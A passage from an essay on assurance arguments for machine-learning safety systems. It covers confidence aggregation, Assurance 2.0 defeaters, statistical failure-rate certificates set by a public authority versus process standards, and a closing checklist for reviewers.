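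This can happen with two simple rules, averaging the confidence scores and multiplying them. Suppose nine sub-claims each have a confidence of 95%, and the tenth, that the car detects pedestrians at night, has no support and scores zero. The average is still 85.5%, even though nobody should drive the car after dark. Multiplying the scores avoids this error, but splitting one 95% sub-claim into five parts with 95% each lowers its score to 77%, although the evidence hasn't changed.

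In one later response, *Safety case confidence propagation based on Dempster–Shafer theory* (2019), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues used different formulas depending on whether sub-claims back each other up or are all necessary. This deals with the night-driving problem if someone classifies the sub-claims correctly, but it doesn't show that the final score predicts which systems turn out to be safe.

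In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby instead have reviewers first look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning might be wrong. The developer has to answer each one or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. People may use numbers to compare the strength of the argument's parts only once the reasoning is sound. In the night-driving example, the missing evidence would defeat the argument before anyone calculated an average.

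This order is better because, although a score can help a team decide what to test next, the evidence doesn't justify a rule that a product can be released once its score reaches 90%. The weakness of Assurance 2.0 is that it depends on reviewers thinking of the right objections, and they may share the developer's blind spots.

### A public failure rate or a careful process

The proposal in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) would shift much of the argument from the developer to the state. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A tester would then sample the product's behaviour and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The product would get a certificate if that limit was no higher than the rate set by the authority.

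The main advantage is that the acceptable risk is decided publicly, where people can challenge it, instead of privately by the developer. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals and can repeat the test after each update. An independent laboratory could also prove a certificate wrong. Process documents are harder to refute, because a company can complete every required step and still build a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten.

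The proposed test takes images that the model classifies correctly and randomly varies them, for example by adding glare or noise. It fits a bell curve to the model's confidence in wrong answers and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would get the highest confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't always fit. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range.

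Their example of an emergency braking system shows a larger problem. It borrows aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours but compares it with a failure rate per image. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 chances to fail. Even for one failure in a billion images, the statistical formula they use (Hoeffding's inequality) would require at least

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

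for 99% confidence. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The example reports no measured failure rate. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same formula needs about 2.3 million images, which is feasible.

Process standards cover problems that sampling can't reveal, such as a forgotten hazard, wrong labels or a hospital with nobody to review deferred cases. ISO 26262 relies on process for software because software faults are not random. Aviation combines a numerical limit with a process standard. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a function of the aircraft, and DO-178 prescribes how to develop and check the software.

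Kläs and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI: the developer should meet a numerical target and also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second condition matters when the target is easy to meet. For example, a new warning that works only half the time may be better than no warning, but a developer who could make it work 90% of the time with little extra effort would still have to do so. Regulators could start by setting public limits on unflagged errors where a test of realistic size can check compliance, and keep process requirements for everything else.

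### A reviewer's checklist

Nobody has counted which flaws most often defeat these arguments, but the examples above fail on a small number of questions:

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Does the top claim name the version, the users and the conditions? | The supplier can update the model without telling the hospital or carmaker |
| Who chose the acceptable error rate, and when? | The developer chose it after seeing the test results |
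| Do the sub-claims cover every serious hazard? | The test counts melanomas but no other skin cancers |
| Do all the numbers use the same unit? | The limit is per hour and the test result is per image |
| Does the argument use upper limits on errors and lower limits on detection? | It uses 0.2% where the data support only 0.5% |
| Which errors does it treat as independent? | It multiplies error rates from neighbouring frames |
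| How many separate people, drives or approaches are in the test? | Millions of cells come from 33 people |
| How accurate are the labels? | The share of wrong labels is close to the error limit |
| What happens outside the intended domain? | The argument assumes this never happens, or relies on a detector whose misses nobody can measure |
| Does a warning lead to a safe action in time? | Nobody has tested the braking distance or the number of staff on a busy day |
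| What result would show that the claim is false? | No one has named a figure, or the person who would stop the system |
| Has someone independent tried to defeat the argument? | The only reviewers are the people who wrote it |
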